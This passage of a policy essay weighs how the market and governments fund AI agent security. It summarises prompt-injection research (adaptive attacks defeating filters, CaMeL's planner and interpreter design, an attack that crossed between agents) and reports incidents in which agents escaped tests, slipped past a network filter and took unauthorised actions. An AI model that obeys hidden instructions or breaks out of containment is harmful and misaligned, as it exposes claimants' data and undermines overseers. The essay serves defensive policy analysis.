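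Other defences leave the model unchanged and filter what it reads. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using both standard and adaptive attacks. In the adaptive attacks, a language model writes a hostile text, learns only whether it worked, reasons about the likely defence and tries again, for six rounds. A filter called PIGuard stopped all the standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adaptive ones got through. A vendor could therefore seriously mislead a buyer by accurately reporting only the result for standard attacks.

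Vague instructions made hijacking easier. On GPT-4o-mini without a defence, standard attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. For more precise requests, the rates were 64% and 43%. A hostile text need not look like an order when it can pass as one more item on the list. People will probably give vaguer and broader instructions to agents they consider more capable, which could make those agents easier to attack.

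### Designing the system so that a hijacked model can do little

The alternative is to assume that some attacks will fool the model and to limit the damage they can do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025.

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to read a claimant's payslip and enter the monthly income. A first model, the planner, receives only the clerk's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the payslip, extracts the income and puts the figure in the claim. A second model, which has no tools, reads the payslip and extracts the figure. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the office's security policies before every tool call. If the payslip contains a hidden instruction to send the last hundred applicants' files, only the second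 model reads it. That model cannot send anything, and the program contains no step that sends email.

Even with this protection, hidden text can make the second model report a false income, and the interpreter cannot check whether the figure is true. Some tasks also let the document determine what the agent does. If a clerk tells the agent to pay the attached bill, the bill determines who gets paid. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that several systems of this type fail on the same sort of payment, and takes this as a limit of the whole approach. CaMeL's designers had already excluded that case from the attacks their system is meant to stop.

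Systems with several agents have another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for job applicants' details and told a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL protected each agent separately. Hostile text in the database passed harmlessly through the first two agents but became part of the third agent's instructions, and that agent emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The researchers closed the gap by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data.

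### What the protection costs in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reported that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on a standard benchmark while keeping task performance "comparable". Later measurements showed a larger loss in performance.

The clearest figures come from Peters-Gill and colleagues. In their attack tests, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate across the five models from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the version with separate channels cut it to zero. They measured the effect on task completion with a different benchmark, made up of 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialists. CaMeL lowered the completion rate there by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Adding the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one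 point for the two strongest models.

So an office with one of those two models would hand roughly 13 more tasks in every hundred back to its staff. Whether that is worthwhile depends on attacks that the benchmark may not contain. GPT-5.5 resisted every fixed attack without CaMeL, so on these figures alone its buyer would lose those tasks and gain no security. But a buyer who expects attackers to adapt, and whose agent can release payments, has good reason to use CaMeL anyway. CaMeL's fixed program should also make some out-of-scope actions harder, since the agent cannot add steps as it goes along.

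Full protection probably has even larger drawbacks than these, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with its security policies switched off. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL without policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model, presumably because they corrupted the program's data without adding steps to the program. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but task completion collapsed.

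Ma and colleagues, who tested mostly smaller models, also found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences. Two of the filters reduced completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. CaMeL reduced them even more on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE, two other designs that restrict an agent's actions, lowered task completion by at most 7 points. However, Progent let through 7.7% of the adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini, which is far too many for an agent that faces repeated attempts. An independent test of ROPE would be useful, because Ma's own group developed it. *The LLMbda Calculus* proposes a design that reportedly gives near-perfect security with no loss of completed tasks, and an independent test of that would be useful too.

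Protection reduces performance most for agents that work a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. Many public offices would need such agents for old systems that have no other interface. The planner is not allowed to see the screen, so it has to write down in advance what to do about every window that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to such agents and tested it on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected agent completed 28% of them on the first try and 57% in at least one of five tries. The comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because the unprotected agent would probably not complete all 109 again either, but a gap that large leaves little doubt that protection reduced performance. The protection was also incomplete, because a fake cookie notice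 in an advertisement could still lead the agent to a malicious site.

Foerster and colleagues found that the quality of the planning model largely determines how much work an agent can still do with the protection in place. Three very different screen-reading models gave almost the same results with the same planner, while changing the planner made a large difference. Peters-Gill and colleagues used one model for every role and so did not test the planner separately. They found that stronger models generally lost less work, with some exceptions. Both papers share an author with the original CaMeL, but the pattern makes sense, since a planner that cannot look at the data has to foresee more. Capability may therefore improve security more by reducing the work lost to protection than by making models hard to fool. An office gets that benefit only if someone builds the protection in and accepts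 that it will still prevent the agent from completing some tasks.

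## Whether the market undersupplies agent security

Protection such as CaMeL, which limits what a hijacked agent can do, takes engineering time and reduces the number of tasks the product completes. Some of the benefit goes to people who never pay the vendor, such as rivals who copy the design and claimants whose files stay private. According to the second premise, companies will therefore spend too little on security and reliability if left to themselves. Several economic arguments support this premise, but they apply to different parts of the work, so the premise may hold for some kinds of spending and fail for others.

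### Public goods

A good is non-rivalrous if one person's use doesn't reduce how much is left for others, and non-excludable if nobody can easily keep out people who haven't paid. Economists usually call something a public good if it is both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces the first property to Paul Samuelson's work in 1954 and the second to Richard Musgrave's in 1959. National defence has both properties and a bag of rice has neither. A film in a cinema is non-rivalrous but excludable, which makes it a club good.

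An office buying laptops should stop when the next laptop would be worth less to it than the price. With a public good, everyone uses the same unit, so the cost of the next unit has to be compared with its value to all users together. Samuelson's condition for the best amount is therefore

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MB₁ is the benefit that the first user gets from a little more of the good, n is the number of users, and MC is the cost of providing that little more.

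Suppose 40 vendors could all use the same regularly updated collection of hijacking attacks, and each analyst who works on it costs $200,000 a year. The first analyst is worth $30,000 a year to each vendor, the second $15,000, the third $7,000 and the fourth $4,000. Across all 40 vendors, that comes to $1.2 million, $600,000, $280,000 and $160,000. Together, the vendors would do best with three analysts, because the fourth would cost more than they would gain. But no vendor would hire even one on its own, since it would pay $200,000 for something worth $30,000 to it.

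The vendors could split the cost of three analysts. Each would pay $15,000 and receive $52,000 in value. But a vendor that refused to pay would still get the collection, so each has a reason to leave the bill to the others. This is the free-rider problem, and it is the standard argument for paying out of taxes. The government would still have to work out how many analysts to hire, and vendors will understate the collection's value if their bills depend on the value they report.

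### Research that its funder cannot keep

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why companies invest too little in research. Research is risky, and insuring it against failure would weaken the researchers' reasons to succeed. It produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they see it, and then they no longer need to pay. Staff take it to their next employer, and any product that uses it reveals some of it. If a company does manage to charge for a discovery, the price keeps out people who could have used it at almost no extra cost, so society benefits less than it could.

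Arrow expected the shortfall to be largest in basic research, whose results mainly feed into other research. CaMeL is a good example. Several groups tested or extended it soon after it came out, and a patent probably could not have made each of them pay for what they learned. Yet many of CaMeL's designers worked at Google and Google DeepMind, so a private company paid for a good part of the work. That is compatible with Arrow's argument, which predicts too little private research rather than none.

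The argument applies to capability research as well, because a new training method leaks to rivals as easily as a new defence does. To justify favouring security research, one has to show that companies capture less of its value than of the value of capability research. They probably do, since customers can see when an agent does more, but often the only visible result of a better defence is a failed attack. Arrow was also comparing the market with an ideal, and governments fall short of that ideal too. He cited a colleague, Charles Hitch, who argued that government funding is also biased against risky research.

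Nobody has a good measure of the shortfall. Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) estimates that the world invests about $400 in AI capabilities for every $1 of philanthropic money for AI safety and security research. This ratio cannot show that total spending is too low, because the $1 leaves out what developers and governments spend on the same research, and no theory specifies what the ratio should be.

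### Who bears the loss

A vendor may also spend too little on protecting its own product, even though it can keep the results to itself. This happens when a failure mostly hurts other people, which economists call an externality. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the classic statement of this problem for computer security, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that trouble is likely wherever the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. He later restated the point in *The Threat*, using Alice, who guards a system, and Bob, who bears the loss when it fails.

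His main evidence was fraud at cash machines. When a customer in the US disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. US banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. The countries surely differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that liability affects both how much companies spend on security and how well they spend it.

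A benefits office could easily end up like the British banks. If a claimant has to prove that the agent misread her payslip, she suffers most of the harm from the error, and the office has little reason to pay for a more reliable agent. The vendor has even less reason to make the agent more reliable, because it answers only to the office. A government can therefore buy carelessly on its citizens' behalf, and strong demand from customers does not guarantee that other people are protected.

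Sometimes the victim has no connection with the product. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but not even $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon. Hugging Face likewise had no part in the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded that such externalities may lead companies to underinvest in security rationally. Where that choice is rational, explaining the risk to companies more clearly would not change it.

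Security spending can also harm others. If a fraudster chooses the weakest of ten offices, an office that improves its defences sends him to one of the other nine. Each office then pays partly to look harder to attack than its neighbours, and all ten together may spend too much. But resisting indiscriminate attacks, such as hostile text on a public web page, helps protect others, because every agent that resists makes the attack less profitable. Many of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's competition worked on several models, so an attacker can use them indiscriminately with little effort. For hijacking, underspending therefore seems the greater danger.

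### How much a vendor would spend

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, published a model of how much a company should spend on security. The company faces a loss L if a breach occurs. By spending an amount z it reduces the chance of a breach, S(z), but each additional dollar reduces that chance by less than the one before. The company chooses z to minimise

S(z) × L + z

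which is its expected loss plus its security spending. It stops when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Suppose a vendor that spends z million dollars on security has a 0.2/(1 + z) chance of a breach, so a vendor that spends nothing has a 20% chance. If the vendor bears L million dollars of the loss from a breach, its expected total cost in millions is z + 0.2L/(1 + z). Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + z)² = 0.2L, or z = √(0.2L) − 1. A vendor that bears $20 million of the loss therefore spends √4 − 1 = 1 million dollars.

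Now suppose that a breach costs claimants, offices and other outsiders a further $160 million. The total loss is then $180 million, so z = √36 − 1 = 5, and the best total spending is $5 million.

| | Vendor spends $1 million | Vendor spends $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach | 10% | 3.3% |
| Vendor's spending plus its expected loss | $3.0 million | $5.7 million |
| Expected loss to others | $16.0 million | $5.3 million |
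| Total cost | $19.0 million | $11.0 million |

The additional $4 million of security saves everyone combined $8 million but leaves the vendor $2.7 million worse off, so a well-informed, competently run vendor would not spend it.

Even the best amount of spending leaves some risk. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for this function and others like it, a company should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of its expected loss without protection. In the example, the total expected loss without protection is $36 million, and the best spending is 14% of that.

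All these figures are invented, and nobody has established what share of the losses from agent failures falls on outsiders. If the share is small, vendors spend only slightly less than they should. The model also assumes that the vendor knows how much each dollar reduces its risk, although attackers adapt to whatever the vendor buys.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

A vendor could still recover the cost of better security by charging more for it, but only if customers can recognise it. George Akerlof explained in 1970 how sellers withdraw good products when buyers can't tell them from bad ones. In Anderson's retelling, a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market.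 Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

An office can watch an agent process sample claims, but it can't easily tell how the agent would handle an attack that nobody has tried yet. Filters such as PIGuard can stop standard attacks and still let many adaptive ones through. If sales brochures list only results on standard attacks, a vendor that spent heavily to stop both kinds would look no better than one that stopped only the standard ones. Competition then favours capability, which is easier to demonstrate.

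Unlike a used-car seller, who knows the car's faults, an AI vendor may not know how well its own agent would withstand a determined attacker. Independent testing would inform the vendor as well as the buyer, though much depends on who pays for it. Anderson found that vendors who paid for their own security evaluations looked for the most lenient evaluator.

Markets for software platforms also reward speed. Customers who have built their work around one product have trouble switching, so a vendor gains a lot by arriving early and fixing the faults later. Anderson considered this perfectly rational and thought it explained why early versions of Windows had such weak security. Strict controls would have made applications harder to write, and Microsoft needed those applications to win the market.

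### Which parts of agent security are public goods

Mahmood calls breakthroughs in AI reliability public goods without qualification. That is true of a method that anyone can read about and use, but not of one a company builds into its own agent and keeps secret. The distinction matters for policy because public money is best suited to work that no company can charge for.

| Work | Can others use it without leaving less? | Can non-payers be kept out? | Kind of good | Case for subsidy |
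|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack data, test methods, open protocols, basic research | Yes | Hardly, once published | Close to public | Strong |
| Threat information shared among developers | Yes | Yes, by limiting membership | Club | Weak |
| Hardening one's own product | Only if they have access to the product | Yes | Largely private | Weak |

Attack data is close to a public good but not fully one, because its owner can keep it secret and sell access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the boundaries between kinds of goods shift with technology and law. Radio broadcasts, for example, became excludable once they were digital. But publishing attack data lets attackers read it and vendors train their models on it, after which a good test result is weak evidence of security. A public testing body could avoid both problems by keeping some of its attack data secret and publishing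 only how each agent performed against it. Those results would still be a public good, and they would also help with the used-car problem.

*Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, includes shared test methods in its list of joint projects. The post also discusses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and databases, which Anthropic released in 2024 for anyone to use. Anthropic had a commercial reason to give the protocol away, because an agent is worth more to customers when it connects to more tools, so the release doesn't refute the idea that companies won't supply public goods. Strict identity checks and narrow permissions make connecting harder, and the post warns that weaknesses in those areas can open new security gaps. Anderson described the same pattern in Windows.

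Threat information is different because developers can share news of attacks within a group and exclude anyone who offers nothing in return, so members have a reason to contribute without a subsidy. According to Mahmood, the obstacle is competition law. Developers fear that antitrust officials will treat cooperation on security as collusion, and in December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors. He wants the commission and the Department of Justice to state that sharing threat intelligence and coordinating security are lawful. Such a statement would cost almost nothing, but small vendors and public offices outside the group would still not hear about new attacks.

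When a vendor makes its own product more secure, its customers benefit and the vendor can charge them for it, so a subsidy would pay for a lot of work the vendor was going to do anyway. That leaves the harm to people who aren't customers, but a government has cheaper ways to deal with it than paying the vendor's costs.

### What companies already do without subsidy

The opposing view is that companies already have strong reasons to make agents secure. Business customers will not connect an agent to their payment systems if they expect it to be hijacked, so a vendor with a reputation for weak security loses its most valuable contracts. Even *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a proposal for more federal research published by the Federation of American Scientists, accepts that companies need security to sell to large businesses and regulated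 industries.

Private funding has followed. Gray Swan is a private company, and Anthropic proposed its hijacking competition. According to the Paris Peace Forum, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors committed more than $10 million to a joint AI safety research fund in 2023. The results show in some developers' newer models, which are much harder to hijack than their predecessors. Those developers had good commercial reasons to make these improvements.

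In 2026 two leading developers also gave up training time, and one gave up a release date, both of which are more valuable than research money. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training, and the company said it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

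These decisions were expensive in a market that rewards speed. A company that did not care about safety failures would not have held back a flagship product, so the private cost of such failures must be substantial.

A vendor that counted only its own losses would still pause after a serious incident, so a pause doesn't show that the private cost of a breach is high enough to make the vendor invest adequately in security. In the Gordon-Loeb example, a vendor that bears only $20 million of a $180 million loss still spends $1 million on security, and it would spend more if it learned from an incident that breaches were more likely than it had thought. The care a vendor took before the incident is a better test of its incentives.

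The record on that test is poor. The August pauses came after agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic discovered its own breaches only because it went looking after OpenAI's incident. Even the best level of spending leaves some risk of a breach, but bad luck is a weak explanation for the roughly 30 unauthorised actions that developers disclosed within a few months. The developers may have misjudged what their agents could do, rather than knowingly saving money on containment. If so, better research and testing would help more than stronger penalties.

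The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that incentives are adequate, since OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public could use the model. But the company made that decision after a summer of incidents had made the danger obvious, and it may also have feared new laws. It is hard to know whether it would have done the same a year earlier, or will do so again once the incidents are forgotten. The pauses also mainly concerned what agents did during developers' own training and tests, so they are little evidence of how much a vendor will spend to stop someone hijacking an agent in a setting such as a benefits office.

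Kraprayoon sensibly expects companies to fix visible failures that drive away customers or lead to lawsuits, such as a chatbot that gives bad service, but to neglect other problems. He expects them to do too little basic research into how models behave, too little to protect AI infrastructure against hostile states, and too little about failures that arise when many agents interact, where it may be unclear which company is responsible. The opposing view is right that customers demand security, but they mostly demand protection from harm they would suffer themselves.

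### Liability, regulation and subsidy

A government that accepts this diagnosis has several options besides spending money, such as making vendors liable for the harm they cause. If the vendor in the Gordon-Loeb example had to pay the full $180 million after a breach, it would choose to spend $5 million on security without any official setting the figure.

Liability works less well when victims can't prove what happened, as the British bank customers found, or when several companies' agents contributed to the harm. A vendor also can't lose more than it owns, so a start-up with $50 million in assets would spend only about $2.2 million on security. Yet the vendor shouldn't have to pay for everything. Arrow observed that people who are fully insured against fire take less care. Similarly, an office that could pass every loss to its vendor would have little reason to restrict the agent's permissions,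 although it is often better placed than the vendor to do so. Some of the liability should therefore stay with the office.

Regulation can require the same protection directly, and it binds competitors too. Mahmood points out that a developer that pays for strong agent security on its own may have less money than its rivals to improve capability. He suggests that Congress set minimum security standards for all large AI developers. But officials would have to know what to require, whereas under liability the vendor works that out.

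Disclosure is a milder form of regulation. After hackers compromised software from the company SolarWinds, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2021) proposed that companies disclose more about their risk controls, breaches and vulnerabilities, so that investors could reward the careful ones. Similar disclosure about agents would help buyers tell which ones are secure. It would help a claimant less, because she doesn't choose which agent handles her file.

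A subsidy is a poor way to make a vendor protect its own product. To raise the vendor's spending from $1 million to $5 million in the example, the government would have to pay 89 cents of every dollar spent, or about $4.4 million. This would leave the vendor $1.8 million better off. A rule or full liability would achieve the same level of security without that payment.

Public money buys much more when it funds research that every vendor can use. Suppose the research makes each dollar of protection twice as effective, so that the chance of a breach becomes 0.2/(1 + 2z). A vendor that counts only its own losses then spends slightly less than before, about $0.9 million, but its chance of a breach falls from 10% to 7.1%, and the expected loss to others falls from $16 million to $11.3 million. With 40 such vendors, research done once reduces outsiders' expected losses by about $187 million. Each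 vendor would still spend far less than the best amount, which is now $3.7 million, so there would still be a reason for liability or minimum standards even if the research were very successful.

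## What public research money for agent security has bought and could buy

The third premise is that governments can supply research that every vendor could use but no company can charge for. They already spend billions on AI, but only a small part clearly goes towards making agents harder to hijack or keeping them within their limits.

### What governments spend now

The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in fiscal 2025, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In 2021, a national commission had recommended $16 billion for fiscal 2025. The $3.3 billion figure does not separate research on capability from research on security.

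The largest new programme is the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 challenges, in fields such as childhood cancer, power grids and quantum computing. None is about the security of AI agents, though one would use agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components.

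More than 15 agencies contribute to the $5 billion over different periods, so it isn't an annual budget and can't be added to the $3.3 billion. The American Institute of Physics reports that the defence department expects to commit over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027. The largest of the first 278 awards, for AI in nuclear energy, is worth $60 million over three years.

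That award pays out more each year than CAISI's whole budget, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts at about $15 million. That figure combines a $10 million appropriation for fiscal 2026 with half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which both the House and Senate bills for fiscal 2027 would give only $5 million, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*.

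Requests for more money are a poor guide to what CAISI will get. The Biden administration asked for $50 million for the centre's predecessor in fiscal 2025 (Center for AI Policy, *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request*, 2024). Congress provided $10 million, the same as in the years before and after (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The Trump administration has asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. When that fiscal year began on 1 October, Congress had not passed any of its regular spending bills (The Vanguard USA, *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, 2026).

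NIST also takes part in the Genesis Mission. In December 2025 NIST put $20 million into two centres run with the non-profit MITRE. One aims to increase drone production tenfold in two years. The other builds agents that detect and repair cyberattacks on power grids, water systems and hospitals.

In the UK, AISI puts its budget at £66 million a year. It also leads the Alignment Project, a grant fund that pools money from governments, companies and charities. The fund started with £15 million in July 2025 and had reached £27 million by February 2026. Another British agency, ARIA, has allotted £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which aims to check an AI system's actions, before they take effect, against a mathematical model of, say, a power grid.

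Canada has a research programme of about C$27 million attached to its AI safety institute, according to the Paris Peace Forum. In July 2026 the European Commission announced dedicated research support for AI security, including a first "SecureAI" topic on resistance to attacks. Germany and Japan have institutes that evaluate models but fund no outside research.

| Programme | Amount | Period | Main purpose | Source |
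|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI research outside defence | About $3.3 billion | Fiscal 2025 | Mixed | CSIS |
| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | Announced July 2026 | AI for science | White House |
| NIST's two centres | $20 million | From December 2025 | Manufacturing, cyber defence | NIST |
| CAISI | About $15 million | Fiscal 2026 | Testing, standards | Institute for Progress |
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million, partly philanthropic | From 2023 | Safety research | NSF |
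| DARPA AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million in prizes | 2023–2025 | Finding and repairing software flaws | DARPA |
| UK AISI | £66 million | Per year | Testing, research | AISI |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | By February 2026 | Research grants | UK government |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | From 2024 | Mathematical guarantees | ARIA |
| Canadian AI safety research | About C$27 million | From 2024 | Safety research | Paris Peace Forum |
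| EU SecureAI topic | No figure given | Announced July 2026 | Resistance to attacks | Paris Peace Forum |

Much of this spending is hard to classify as either capability or security research. NIST's cyber-defence agents should make water systems safer, but they are also more capable agents, and an agent with authority to change a water company's network is itself worth hijacking. CAISI tests how well models can break into computers, which is a capability, in order to improve security. Research into how models work internally could improve either capability or security.

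CAISI's budget is less than 0.5% of the $3.3 billion. The US share for agent security is higher, because the NSF and DARPA fund relevant projects inside broader programmes, but nobody appears to have added them up. A government that wanted to move money towards security would first have to find out how much it already spends on it.

### What DARPA's programmes produced

DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019, before language-model agents existed in their present form. The concern then was mostly image recognition. Researchers had shown, for example, that a few stickers could make a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Researchers kept proposing defences against such tricks, and others kept breaking them, often within weeks. GARD funded theory, new defences, and a common way to test defences against attackers who know how those defences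 work.

The tests from DARPA's GARD programme lasted better than its defences. GARD's teams released Armory, a platform for running standardised attacks, and a collection of photographs of real objects designed to fool detectors. They also extended the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of attacks and defences. In 2024 DARPA passed the results to the Pentagon's chief AI office. The programme produced no general defence. In 2024, the best-defended image classifiers still misclassified about a quarter of the images in one standard test when under attack.

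It's hard to tell how much of this would have existed without GARD. IBM had released the toolbox in 2018, before the programme began, so DARPA paid to improve and spread an existing tool. That probably counts as a success, because a company may start a shared library of attacks for its own reasons and then neglect it.

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, had a narrower aim and clearer results. DARPA and the health research agency ARPA-H asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided technical support. Seven small companies received $1 million each to enter. Seven teams won $2 million each in the semi-final of August 2024. In the final a year later, the top three won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

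For the final, the organisers planted 70 flaws in real programs. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of them (77%, up from 37% in the semi-final) and repaired 43 (61%, up from 25%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 repairs for those. The average cost per task was about $152. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and the agencies offered another $1.4 million to teams that got the technology into use in critical infrastructure.

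Less than a year after the final, Anthropic's Claude Mythos found more than a thousand serious flaws in widely used software in under a month, according to the Paris Peace Forum. The finalists had a limited budget and a fixed list of programs, so the comparison is unfair to them. But it suggests that companies would have built strong flaw-finding systems without the contest, since finding flaws draws heavily on general coding ability. Public money probably contributed more to repairing flaws than to finding them. Volunteers maintain much of the world's free software and can't pay for repairs, and newly discovered flaws are dangerous until somebody fixes them. In July 2026 the US government launched a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to coordinate such repairs across critical infrastructure.

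Neither programme tried to stop an agent from obeying hidden text in a payslip. The AI Cyber Challenge used AI to secure other software, and GARD mostly studied models that classify things rather than act. GARD's main lesson still applies to agents, because the filters that stop standard hijacking attacks fail against adaptive ones, as the image defences of 2019 did. DARPA has since started a programme called SABER to find weaknesses in the military's own AI systems by attacking them.

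### Which way of paying suits which problem

A grant makes sense when nobody knows what a solution would look like, as with making a model reliably separate instructions from data. A sponsor of such work can only choose promising people and wait. But grants are slow. One American philanthropic funder told the Paris Peace Forum that it needed at least five months to get from a call for proposals to payment, and most public schemes invite proposals once a year. AISI, by contrast, took no more than three months to revise its estimate of how fast models' hacking skills were growing. A researcher who proposes to test this year's agents may receive the money after vendors have replaced those agents.

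Peer review is inconsistent as well as slow. Beyond a summary verdict, two reviewers agree on a proposal about as often as chance would predict. The Volkswagen Foundation has experimented with drawing lots among applications above a quality threshold. Kraprayoon prefers small, fast grants through existing NSF programmes, and cites a finding that an earlier version of such grants produced "transformative" results in more than 10% of projects. That figure depends heavily on who decides what is transformative, but the grants were small enough that even a few real successes would justify them.

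A prize suited the AI Cyber Challenge because the organisers had planted the flaws and could easily check who had found them. A prize may also have to work partly like a grant. DARPA paid out $21 million of the $29.5 million before the final, and without that money small teams could hardly have spent two years building their systems.

A contest among attackers can be cheap. Gray Swan's hijacking competition cost less than $5 in prize money per successful attack, though the organisers had large costs of their own. A contest among defenders would be harder to run fairly. Entrants would tune their agents to known attacks, so the sponsor would need attackers who keep adapting. The sponsor would also have to score completed work, since an agent that refuses every task can't be hijacked.

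In an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a set quantity of a product if someone makes one that meets a specification. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Such commitments suit products that engineers roughly know how to build but that have no assured buyers. Suppose a hijack-resistant agent for old benefits software would cost $20 million to develop and would earn $40 million if agencies adopted it. A vendor that sees a 30% chance of adoption expects to earn $12 million and doesn't build it. If a firm commitment raises the chance to 80%, the vendor expects $32 million and does. The government pays nothing if no product passes, but it must be able to write a specification that a useless product would fail.

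Shared test facilities suit work with a high fixed cost and many users. A small vendor can't afford a permanent team to attack its agents. The R Street Institute (2025), which generally favours free markets, wants the federal government to fund open-access testbeds where researchers and developers can try out agents safely. It also wants more research into attacks on agents, because no one is clearly responsible for many of the risks.

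An in-house institute is the natural choice when the work needs classified information or companies' confidential models, or when officials need an answer quickly. Its main difficulty is pay. The Institute for Progress assumes a salary of $195,200 for CAISI's technical staff, or about $350,000 with overheads. The best researchers could earn far more in industry. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI needs enough money to attract talented people for "tours of duty". Short stays can keep an institute's knowledge current, but staff who expect to return to a developer may be reluctant to embarrass one.

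### What the rival proposals would buy

Proposed budgets for AI research differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mostly because they would fund different things.

| Proposal | Sum per year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| House bill on CAISI | $20 million | CAISI's existing work, somewhat enlarged |
| "Limited" CAISI, Institute for Progress | $26 million | Basic evaluations and standards |
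| Mahmood | Tens of millions | DARPA and NSF grants and prizes for reliability and security |
| Fellowship, Kraprayoon | $40 million | Young researchers and small, fast grants |
| "Equipped" CAISI, Institute for Progress | $84 million | All of CAISI's tasks under the AI Action Plan |
| "CAISI+" | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Advanced evaluations in secure computing facilities |
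| Garimella | At least $3 billion from fiscal 2028 | The Genesis Mission |

"CAISI+" comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The last row comes from *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (Washington Examiner, 2026), an opinion piece by Suresh Garimella. He is president of the University of Arizona and chairs the energy department's advisory subcommittee on the Genesis Mission.

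Garimella's $3 billion would pay for teams of scientists and for connecting supercomputers, laboratories, quantum systems and datasets. Despite the headline, it is not a programme to contain agents. He argues that the Genesis Mission can show how to build AI with security "designed in from the start". He may be right, but he reserves none of the money for security research, so a government could spend the full amount and learn nothing new about hijacking. He also leads a university, and universities are among the institutions that would receive support.

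Mahmood has in mind about $30 million a year, which would employ around 85 researchers at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 each. The same sum would cover a prize pool the size of the AI Cyber Challenge's every year instead of once. That seems enough to keep a public collection of attacks current and to run independent tests of designs such as CaMeL, but it would not cover secure computing facilities on the scale of "CAISI+".

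With the limited budget, CAISI could test new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers. With the equipped budget, it could also test more often, help run DARPA projects and work on how companies should respond to incidents. Much of either budget would go on weapons risks and foreign competition rather than on whether an agent can safely handle benefit claims. The Institute for Progress does, however, single out tests for backdoors and resistance to attack as an open research problem, on which staff numbers "could scale much further before hitting diminishing returns".

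Kraprayoon also suggests that agencies could redirect 5–10% of their existing AI research money to security and assurance. That would be $165–330 million a year of the $3.3 billion, several times the cost of his fellowship, and it would need no new appropriation. But other research would lose the same amount, and there might be too few people to do that much additional work.

### Whether the money would add research

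Additionality is the research that would not have existed without public money. A programme that publishes many papers can still have low additionality if companies would have paid for the same work.

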